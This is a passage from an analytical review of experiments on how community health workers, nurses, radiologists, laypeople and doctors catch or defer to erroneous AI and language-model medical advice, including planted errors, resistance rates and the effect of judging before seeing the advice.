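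The worker, the model and the panel each make a decision for every patient, so the study could measure how often the worker is right when the model is wrong. Nobody seems to know this rate for community health workers. Referral is a yes-or-no decision, so when the worker and the model are both wrong, they agree, and nothing prompts the worker to reconsider. The number of cases in which only the worker is right is therefore a rough upper limit on how many of the model's referral errors the worker could catch.

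To plan the study, Menon and colleagues assumed that workers would be right 73.3% of the time. They expected a good model to be right about 91% of the time, based on an early version of a benchmark. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that all five models outscored local clinicians on that benchmark. At 91%, the model would be wrong about 70 times in 800 consultations. If its errors were independent of the workers', the workers alone would have decided about 51 of those 70 cases correctly. If the model went wrong only where the workers did too, they would have decided none of them correctly. The study could show where the actual number falls between these two, but not how many correct decisions workers would abandon after reading the model's advice.

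It will also reveal little about emergencies, because the protocol excludes patients who need immediate care. A toddler who had a convulsion that morning, for example, would probably not be enrolled. As in Kano, the model will have no information about symptoms that never came up in the consultation, and here the panel won't either. The follow-up visits may uncover some of these cases.

PATH promised results for September 2025, and the protocol gave December 2025, but the team does not appear to have published any yet. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a second Nigerian trial, which also appears to have no published results. In that trial, unlike the first, extension workers hear the model's answers, by calling a toll-free number.

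### Indian community health workers shown wrong answers

At least one team has shown community health workers deliberately wrong answers and counted how many they accepted. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, worked with 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan. India has nearly a million ASHAs, typically women with a high-school education who serve their own communities. The 61 averaged 15 years on the job, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model.

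In August 2024, a researcher met each worker alone and showed her four mock-ups of WhatsApp chats. Each contained a question from an ASHA and a short answer presented as a chatbot's, and the worker said whether she would follow the advice. The researchers had written all the answers without a language model and had deliberately made about half of them wrong. The questions came from the ASHAs' own training material. Half had a clear answer, such as when to give a newborn the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. The rest were about situations where the official answer is hard to carry out, such as when a family refuses to let a woman give birth in hospital.

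The researchers also varied who seemed to be speaking. One chatbot was neutral, one described what most ASHAs in the area did, one told a story about a fellow ASHA, and one quoted the health department. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and combine both kinds of question.

| Chatbot's voice | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
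| What most ASHAs do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All | 103 of 121 (85%) | 74 of 123 (60%) |

Overall, the workers rejected 40% of the wrong answers. This figure is closer than a resistance rate to what a clinic needs to know, which is how much wrong advice gets past the reviewer. It is not itself a resistance rate because the workers were not asked for their own answers first. The conditions were fairly favorable, since the answers were only a sentence or two long, the workers had trained in the subjects, and the errors in the paper's examples were always in what the answer included rather than what it left out. However, the workers were judging hypothetical cases in front of a researcher, which may have made them more inclined to agree with every answer.

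Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ambiguity made the workers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is thin, since the workers followed 37 of the model's 63 wrong answers to the clear questions and 37 of its 60 wrong answers to the contested ones.

The chatbot's voice mattered far more. When it spoke as the health department, the workers rejected 23 of 25 wrong answers and still followed nine in ten of the right ones, so they were not simply rejecting everything it said. Because the researchers assigned the voices at random, the workers who accepted wrong answers from a chatbot speaking as a fellow ASHA probably knew about as much as those who rejected them from the department, and many must have had the knowledge to object. That looks more like automation bias than ignorance, although Wadhwa and colleagues point out that trusting an experienced colleague usually serves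 ASHAs well.

The interviews fit this. One worker said of the health department's chatbot that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". Another worker read a message saying that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the message added that an ASHA from her own health centre had given the same advice. She supposed it was "some new update I hadn't been trained on" and agreed with it.

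The voices differed in content as well as tone, however. "Health department guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist" is a false claim about guidelines that the workers had studied. "An ASHA at your health centre stopped counselling the family" could be true, and a worker has to decide whether the colleague was right. Some of the difference may come from the first kind of statement being easier to check against memory. The effect is large, but it is based on 25 wrong answers in one voice and 36 in the other, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a product around it. As Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, the official tone might also stop making people pause once they had heard it every day. The workers didn't like the official voice either. In side-by-side comparisons, they chose the storytelling chatbot 53 times out of 61 and the health department's 11 times out of 61.

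Real models are wrong less than half the time, so a larger share of workers' rejections would be mistaken. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 answers and workers behave as they did on average in this experiment. They would reject about 4 of the 10 wrong answers and 13 of the 90 right ones. More than three quarters of their objections would then be mistaken, and a supervisor who took the calls might soon stop taking them seriously. With the rates for the health department's voice, about half of the objections would be justified.

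An older finding is consistent with this. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper about training chatbots for ASHAs, reports that before language models came into use, Okolo and colleagues found that these workers often regarded AI output as infallible.

### Nurses and clinical officers

The evidence on nurses is thinner. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, judged AI recommendations on short written cases. They accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. On average they reported trusting these less than the correct ones, so some may have accepted advice they doubted.

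Kücking and colleagues tested 223 physicians and nurses with an AI system that assessed whether the skin around a wound had gone soft from moisture. According to Tajima's (2026) summary in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, and incorrect advice made participants less accurate. Participants with more work experience were less likely to follow the incorrect advice.

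Tajima also uses a simulation to estimate how accurate a model must be before inexperienced nurses can safely use it on complex cases. The model must be at least 89% accurate for its mistakes to cause errors in fewer than 10% of decisions. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative, and the data behind the simulated nurses' reliance on AI came from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates. The result also depends on an assumption that nurses do little checking. At 89% accuracy, the simulated novice follows about 94% of all advice, right or wrong, so keeping errors below 10% requires a model that is wrong only slightly more than 10% of the time.

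No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how many planted errors clinical officers catch in the advice they are given. The closest evidence is the review of Kenyan records, where clinical officers seemed to adopt harmful advice at least partly in 58% of cases. That is close to the 60% for the ASHAs and the 50% for the nurses, but the tasks differed so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

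## Laypeople, students and doctors reading medical images with wrong AI advice

The studies of health workers in Nigeria, Kenya and India mostly used different tasks, so they reveal little about how much training helps people catch a model's errors. Experiments with medical images can answer that question better, because researchers can show the same pictures and wrong suggestions to people with very different training. Researchers also usually know the right answer, sometimes from a biopsy. The main drawback is that the advice is often just a label on a picture, whereas a language model may give a health worker several paragraphs to read.

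### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested grades were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them, but were wrong for 12 of the next 40.

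| Radiologists' experience | Right grade, suggestion right | Right grade, suggestion wrong | Average if the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 76.7% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the right grade more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could easily miss this gap, because with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the two groups would be less than four percentage points apart.

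Some of the drop from 80% to 20% probably reflects the help that right suggestions gave, because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones. Inexperienced radiologists would presumably also have made more mistakes without any suggestion. The bias scores when the suggested grade was too high are more direct evidence of deference. They averaged 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

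An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. If people read text in a similar way, a reply that leaves out a child's convulsion might draw the worker's attention to what it does discuss, as well as failing to remind them of the convulsion.

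These results do not show that radiologists do worse with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. AI can improve detection overall and still mislead radiologists when it is wrong, provided it is seldom wrong.

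*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. All the advice came from human experts, but some doctors saw it labelled as AI advice.

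Among the internal and emergency doctors, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and 17% gave the right one both times. Among the radiologists, both figures were 28%. These shares imply that radiologists were right in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other doctors in about 38%. When the advice was right, the radiologists' accuracy was about 40 points higher and the other doctors' about 38. Specialist training therefore made doctors more accurate whether the advice was right or wrong, but it did not reduce the difference in accuracy between the two.

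Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who were wrong both times "susceptible", and conclude that susceptibility varies widely between individuals. But with only two cases per doctor, luck could produce most of that variation. If every internal or emergency doctor had the same 38% chance of being right each time, 39% of them would be wrong twice, close to the 42% who were. This may be why nothing the researchers measured about the doctors predicted susceptibility.

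The radiologists were better at noticing poor advice. They rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists also rated advice lower when it carried the AI label, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. As in Kano, what people said about the advice poorly predicted how they used it.

### Laypeople judging moles

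Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied people with even less training, who had no medical background. They also tested explanations written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. A trade report on the published article, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main figures as the 2025 version.

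The participants were 623 laypeople, 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students. Each of them looked at 12 photographs of skin. An image-recognition system supplied a diagnosis for each photograph, and the researchers randomly assigned every participant to one of four ways of presenting it:

- the diagnosis and the system's confidence in it, with nothing else
- a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the system
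- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images

GPT-4V only explained the system's diagnoses. The researchers gave it the system's answer, right or wrong, and told it to explain the diagnosis as briefly as possible and add nothing else, so it had no opportunity to disagree. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident. Any general conclusion about language models should account for the prompt and for the age of the model, which the researchers used in 2024.

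After a short lesson on the signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the laypeople judged whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The system was right about 10 of each person's 12 images. Seeing its advice raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether the advice was right. The changes below are in percentage points.

| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
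|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The model-written explanations helped most when the system was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Neither difference from showing the diagnosis alone was statistically significant by itself, but the gap between results with right and wrong advice was 11 points wider with the explanations, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

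At these rates, laypeople would be more accurate on average with the model-written explanations than with the bare diagnosis whenever the system was right more than about 58% of the time. Anyone choosing among the four formats by average accuracy would therefore nearly always pick the model-written explanations, even though they misled people most.

The following adoption and resistance rates are rough estimates, assuming laypeople's unaided accuracy was about 70% whether or not the system was right. With GPT-4V's explanations, they adopted about 44% of the right answers they had missed and kept about 70% of their own right answers against wrong advice. With the diagnosis alone, they adopted about 28% and kept about 79%. The explanations thus made people more willing to switch to both right and wrong answers, though the increase was somewhat larger for right ones.

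The laypeople's resistance rate of 70% is slightly higher than that of the dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues, who kept 65% of their right answers. Since laypeople are not better judges of skin than those physicians, the comparison mainly shows that resistance rates depend on the task as well as the person, and that rates from different experiments are hard to compare.

Almost all of the laypeople's improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI prevented some false alarms, but a health programme intended mainly to reduce missed cancers would have gained very little from it, despite the better average accuracy.

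The false explanations were hard to dispute because they were seldom plainly false. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely described features that were absent from the image, and more often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the system had misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The laypeople had just learned that asymmetry is a sign of melanoma. They could look at the mole, see that it was somewhat uneven, and take this as confirmation. A dermatologist would know that harmless moles can be uneven too.

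When the system was wrong, these explanations also weakened the connection between people's confidence and their accuracy. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations, and when the system was right, laypeople gained more from GPT-4V's poor explanations than from poor heat maps or poorly matched images. They were apparently not very good at telling a strong explanation from a weak one. (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares different formats of written explanation in radiology.)

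In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, Dratsch had suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. Laypeople in the diagnosis-only group also saw the system's confidence, yet they still did 14.6 points worse when the advice was wrong. Every group saw a confidence figure, so we can't tell whether it reduced the drop, but it clearly didn't eliminate it.

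### How much the doctors had to lose

The doctors' task was much harder. They saw a photograph with no patient history and typed up to three diagnoses, with the help of a list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a lymphoma of the skin. The system was correct about 79% of the time, but only because the researchers had selected the images. In ordinary testing, its accuracy averaged 48% on those four conditions.

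Without the system, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Its advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The diagnosis alone helped most, by 25.8 points, and GPT-4V's explanations helped least, by 17.7 points, although that difference could be due to chance. When the system was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by about two points at most.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the doctors were resilient and call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall". Zewe goes further in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reporting that clinicians "caught AI errors". The accuracy figures do not establish either claim.

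The main problem is a floor effect, meaning that the doctors' scores were already so low that they could hardly fall. They were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could drop by at most 11.5 points. The laypeople, who were right around 70% of the time, lost about 30% of their correct answers when GPT-4V's explanations accompanied wrong advice. If the doctors had lost the same share, their accuracy would have dropped by only 3.5 points.

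The experiment was far too small to detect such a drop. For each way of presenting the diagnosis, perhaps 20 to 25 doctors gave their own answer first. Each saw two or three wrong suggestions, so at 11.5% accuracy a whole group would have started with about six or seven right answers on those cases. A 30% drop would be a loss of about two answers.

The doctors' task also hid most of any deference to the AI. When there are only two possible answers, a person who switches to the AI's wrong answer must have been right before, so every such switch lowers accuracy. With hundreds of possible answers, the person may already have been wrong. Suppose a doctor thinks a rash is psoriasis and switches to the system's suggestion of Lyme disease, but the rash is eczema. The doctor has followed wrong advice, but the accuracy score does not change because both diagnoses were wrong. Measuring whether doctors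 resisted wrong advice would require counting how often they ended up with the system's wrong diagnosis, but Xu and colleagues report accuracy instead.

It hardly matters to the patient whether a doctor's wrong diagnosis came from the AI. If the doctors did about as well on these images as on the rest, their first diagnosis was wrong in nearly nine out of ten cases where the system was wrong, so they weren't catching its errors in any useful sense. A doctor who can't name a rash can still protect the patient by referring them to a dermatologist. The researchers asked whether the doctors would refer, but the 2025 version of the paper doesn't report their answers, which might have been the most useful results in the study.

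An accuracy of 11.5% is weak evidence of how primary care doctors perform in a clinic, where they can ask questions and examine the patient. Xu and colleagues say the figure is in line with earlier research on photographs. The sample may also be flawed. One of the statistical tables for the doctors includes an estimate for participants under 18, so at least one participant either gave a false age or was not a doctor.

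The doctors' confidence ratings provide some better evidence of judgement. Among doctors who saw GPT-4V's explanations, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. The correlation also held up better when the system was wrong than it did with the other three formats. This matters because a doctor who knows when to be unsure is more likely to look something up or ask a colleague. However, judging by its reported p-value, the 0.49 correlation seems to be based on only about 26 doctors.

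### Students and the definition of deference

The medical students did the same task as the doctors, so comparing these two groups is fairer than comparing laypeople with doctors. Xu and colleagues counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the system was right.

This definition works fairly well for the laypeople. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would get both wrong-advice images wrong only 9% of the time, so few independent people would be misclassified as deferential. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get every wrong-advice image wrong 78% of the time if there were two and 69% of the time if there were three, assuming that the cases are independent. Most doctors would therefore count as deferential even if none of them had looked at the advice.

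The deferential share was 6.7 points higher among students than among doctors (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13), after adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics. Lower unaided accuracy among the students could explain this gap even if they deferred no more than the doctors did. For example, if unaided accuracy was 8% for students and 11.5% for doctors, the students' deferential share would be six to nine points higher even if everyone ignored the wrong advice. Xu and colleagues do not adjust for unaided accuracy, and they show the students' figure only in a chart, without stating the number in the text.

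Students may well defer to the AI more than doctors do. That would fit the results for inexperienced radiologists, and Xu and colleagues report that the students relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. The deferential share, however, is only weak evidence that students defer more.

The study is even weaker evidence that resistance grows steadily with experience. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". In the study's table, compared with people with one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 4 points lower among those with five to ten years, 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20, and 3 points lower among those with more than 20. The 4-point and 3-point differences could be due to chance.

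Knowing about skin disease mattered about as much as being a doctor. The deferential share was 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease, whatever their role. The floor effect could explain some of this difference too. If the pattern is real, it is mildly encouraging for community health workers, who can learn a few conditions thoroughly without a medical degree.

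Zewe also reports that the most deferential users performed worst without AI. Among the doctors, this is nearly true by definition, because a single right answer on an image with wrong advice takes a doctor out of the deferential group, and doctors who are right more often are more likely to give one. The laypeople's result is more informative because they had more right answers to abandon. Deferential laypeople were right 65.8% of the time before seeing the advice, compared with 72.5% for the others, but the same circularity probably explains part of that gap.

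*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study of computer prompts for mammograms by Povyakalo and colleagues. The prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. Good readers have more right answers that a bad prompt can turn into wrong ones, so they can look more vulnerable than weak readers in an experiment even if they are no more gullible.

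The resistance rate avoids this problem by counting only the cases in which the person was right before seeing the wrong advice. Roy and colleagues use it to test AI agents, and it would have worked for Xu's participants who answered before seeing the advice. The doctors would have needed an easier task to give enough right answers to count.

### Judging before seeing the advice

In Gaube's experiment, doctors saw the advice together with the X-ray, so they couldn't form their own view first. Gaube and colleagues think this may have fixed a diagnosis in the doctors' minds and led them to look for features that supported it. Doctors usually take a first look themselves before consulting a colleague.

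To test the effect of order, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned when participants saw the AI advice. Some diagnosed each image alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. The others saw the advice from the start, and the researchers then hid it and asked them to reconsider, so that everyone made two decisions.

People who saw the advice first were more often deferential, by an average of 8.4 points among laypeople. Among doctors, the difference was largest with GPT-4V's explanations, at 19 points. The floor effect is less of a concern here than in the comparison of students with doctors. Because people were randomly assigned to see the advice first or later, the two groups should have had about the same unaided accuracy, and roughly the same number of people in each should have been classed as deferential by accident.

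The differences are still uncertain. None was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, and 19 points in such small groups of doctors amounts to about four or five people. The effect is plausible and appeared in the expected direction in both populations, but Xu and colleagues overstate it when they call their result "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

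Whether people judged the image before or after seeing the advice made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. Laypeople who judged first were half a point more accurate than those who saw the advice first, and doctors who judged first were two points less accurate, but both differences were well within the range of chance. The order could still have affected how much people deferred to the advice. When a system is right about four times in five, people who defer to it more will gain roughly as much accuracy on the many images it gets right as they lose on the few it gets wrong. A clinic that compared only overall accuracy could easily conclude that the order was unimportant, even if judging first prevented some of the worst mistakes.

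If answering before seeing the AI's advice does help people resist wrong advice, Chanda's dermatology physicians and the Kano workers, who all answered first, would probably follow wrong advice more often in a clinic where it is already on the screen. Gaube's doctors might have resisted more wrong advice if they had looked at the X-rays alone first.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice also helps less when the worker's own judgement is poor. The Kano workers judged first and still followed about a third of the unhelpful suggestions. A worker who has written "convulsion this morning, refer" can compare that note with a reply that never mentions the convulsion, but a worker who does not know that a convulsion is a danger sign will probably leave the referral out of the plan too.

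## Qualified doctors given recommendations with planted errors

In studies in Pakistan and the United States, doctors missed many of the errors that researchers had deliberately put into the advice they were given. If reviewers miss errors mainly because they lack medical knowledge, doctors should catch most of a model's serious mistakes.

### Six cases, three with wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025, published in *NEJM AI* as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

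Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written patient cases). They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each one alongside their usual references. Half the doctors saw unaltered recommendations. The other half saw recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

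| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The two rows largely measure the same thing. The reasoning score also gave credit for alternative diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed them, and sensible next steps. But the scoring rules in MedPath's copy gave 18 points for the best leading diagnosis and at most one for any other single item. The preregistered plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave the leading diagnosis only two points.

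These averages understate the effect of wrong advice on a single case, because they appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. The 76.1% figure matches 100.5 right answers out of 132 (22 doctors with six cases each), counting a reasonable alternative as half. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole loss came from the three with planted errors and was twice as large there. For the leading diagnosis, that would be about 29 points before adjustment and 37 after, and the doctors would have been right in between 54% and 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

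NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. A planted error can't mislead a doctor who doesn't read it, so the loss on those cases would be even larger among the doctors who did consult the model, at 41 to 52 points.

### Misled, or only deprived of help

As with the radiologists reading mammograms, part of that loss may only reflect how much correct advice helped the other doctors. In the abstract of the talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted physicians, but the comparison group had error-free advice.

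*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial by the same team, in which all 60 doctors had AI training. Those with access to a model scored 27.5 points higher than those without. In the later trial, doubling the 14-point difference in the reasoning score gives a loss of 28 points on the flawed cases. Doctors given wrong advice may therefore have done about as badly as they would have without a model, but the two trials used different cases, so the match could be a coincidence. The later trial also does not establish how many right diagnoses the doctors abandoned, since they did not have to commit to an answer before consulting the model.

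A pathology study comes closer to measuring that. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and giving up a right answer in 38.

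Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments, which looks reassuring next to the Pakistani results, but the resistance rate must have been lower than 93% because it would exclude many of those assessments. How much lower can't be calculated from the counts. More than half of the switches were for the worse.

### The limits of AI-literacy training

Wrong advice could still mislead the Pakistani doctors after twenty hours of training. The training may have helped them, but neither trial can show whether it did, because every doctor in both had taken it. Qazi's abstract attributes the 27.5-point gain in the earlier trial to "a structured AI literacy intervention", although the groups had the same training and differed in their access to the model.

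Such courses probably have limited benefit, because a doctor who has learned that models make mistakes still has to work out which of the six recommendations are wrong. General caution makes people slower to accept all advice, so it tends to raise the resistance rate and lower the adoption rate together. To raise resistance without lowering adoption, the doctor has to recognize that a particular answer is wrong, which usually takes medical knowledge that a course on prompting does not teach.

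Medical students had the same difficulty. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, and then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started out weakest, and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot's influence higher than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether it had made them more accurate. Here too, everyone attended the lecture, so the results don't show whether it reduced the number who got worse.

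Instruction is not always useless. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made non-experts less likely to pick up an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which could be more useful than a general warning. If a health worker knows that a particular model often overlooks convulsions, they know what to look for. (Qazi's team has since tested warnings attached to individual recommendations, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

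### Replies to patients' messages

The American experiment was closer to the routine reviewing that a busy clinic requires. More than 100 US health systems use generative AI to help with messages from patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The model drafts a reply, and a doctor checks it before sending. Biro and colleagues, whose study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors:

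- a typing error in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it can resemble a stomach bug, but a child who has it needs urgent treatment.

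epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with any given error. Only five corrected the reply about the child. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four.

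Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 doctors missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that counted every edited reply as checked would overestimate how much checking its doctors do.

Nineteen of the 20 doctors found the drafts helpful, 18 considered them trustworthy and 15 considered them safe to use. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But all but one of these doctors had just approved at least one faulty reply, so their opinion of the tool's safety was a poor guide to how safely they were using it. The Kano workers were similarly confident in their model, though they mostly ignored its suggestions.

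The study had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft, particularly at the end of a long list of messages, so the AI did not necessarily cause all of these failures. The miss rate still matters for a clinic that relies on doctors to catch the model's errors.

Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, suggest that developers highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, to remind doctors to verify them. This might have helped with the typing error, but it would have done little for the child because the reply did not mention ketoacidosis.

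Biro and Ratwani also describe a test of software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. They found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, most commonly omissions. The message experiment does not show whether doctors find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Two of its four errors were failures to recognise an emergency, but the doctors missed the four at similar rates, and with 20 doctors a difference of one or two people means very little.

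### Medical knowledge and attention

Any primary care doctor should know that ketoacidosis is an emergency, so the 15 doctors who let the reply through probably knew enough to correct it. They may have been checking whether the draft read well instead of working out what was wrong with the child. A community health worker could make the same mistake, and could also miss the error because their training never covered ketoacidosis. Less-trained workers would therefore probably miss more of these errors than the doctors did.

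No experiment has confirmed this, because neither Qazi's trial nor Biro's included less-trained workers for comparison. Comparisons across studies are confusing. The ASHAs in Rajasthan rejected 40% of the wrong answers they saw, while the American doctors corrected about a third of the faulty drafts. The ASHAs had an easier task, and were surely not better clinicians. They judged one short answer at a time on familiar subjects, whereas the doctors had to notice a problem unprompted in a series of 18 messages that could be about anything.

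The difficulty of reviewing the advice may therefore matter as much as who reviews it. A community health worker who checks short answers about five childhood illnesses could catch a larger share of the errors than a doctor who checks long answers about any condition. On the same task, the doctor would presumably do better, but perhaps by less than the difference in training suggests. In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, experience made only a moderate difference among radiologists reading the same images. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports automation bias rates of 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced.

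### When errors are rare

Both experiments contained far more errors than a clinic would normally see. Half of the recommendations given to Qazi's flawed-advice group were wrong, as were 22% of Biro's drafts. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies would have been unsafe if doctors had sent them unedited. Physicians found harmful recommendations in about 8% of the Kenyan records. Newer models probably make fewer such errors.

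The average harm shrinks as errors become rarer. If wrong advice lowers doctors' accuracy by 29 points on the cases it affects, a model that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower it by about 1.4 points overall, compared with 14 points in the trial. But reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts made doctors less vigilant even in their experiment.

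The most direct evidence comes from a non-medical task. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked 208 members of the public to search cloudy images for a perfect letter T among shapes that looked like an L. A simulated algorithm drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. The algorithm was right in 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group.

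Sometimes the box was around an L and the image contained no T. This error should be easy to catch, because it only requires looking inside the box. People who worked with a poor algorithm almost always caught it, but those whose algorithm was right 95% of the time caught it significantly less often, which suggests that they had stopped looking carefully.

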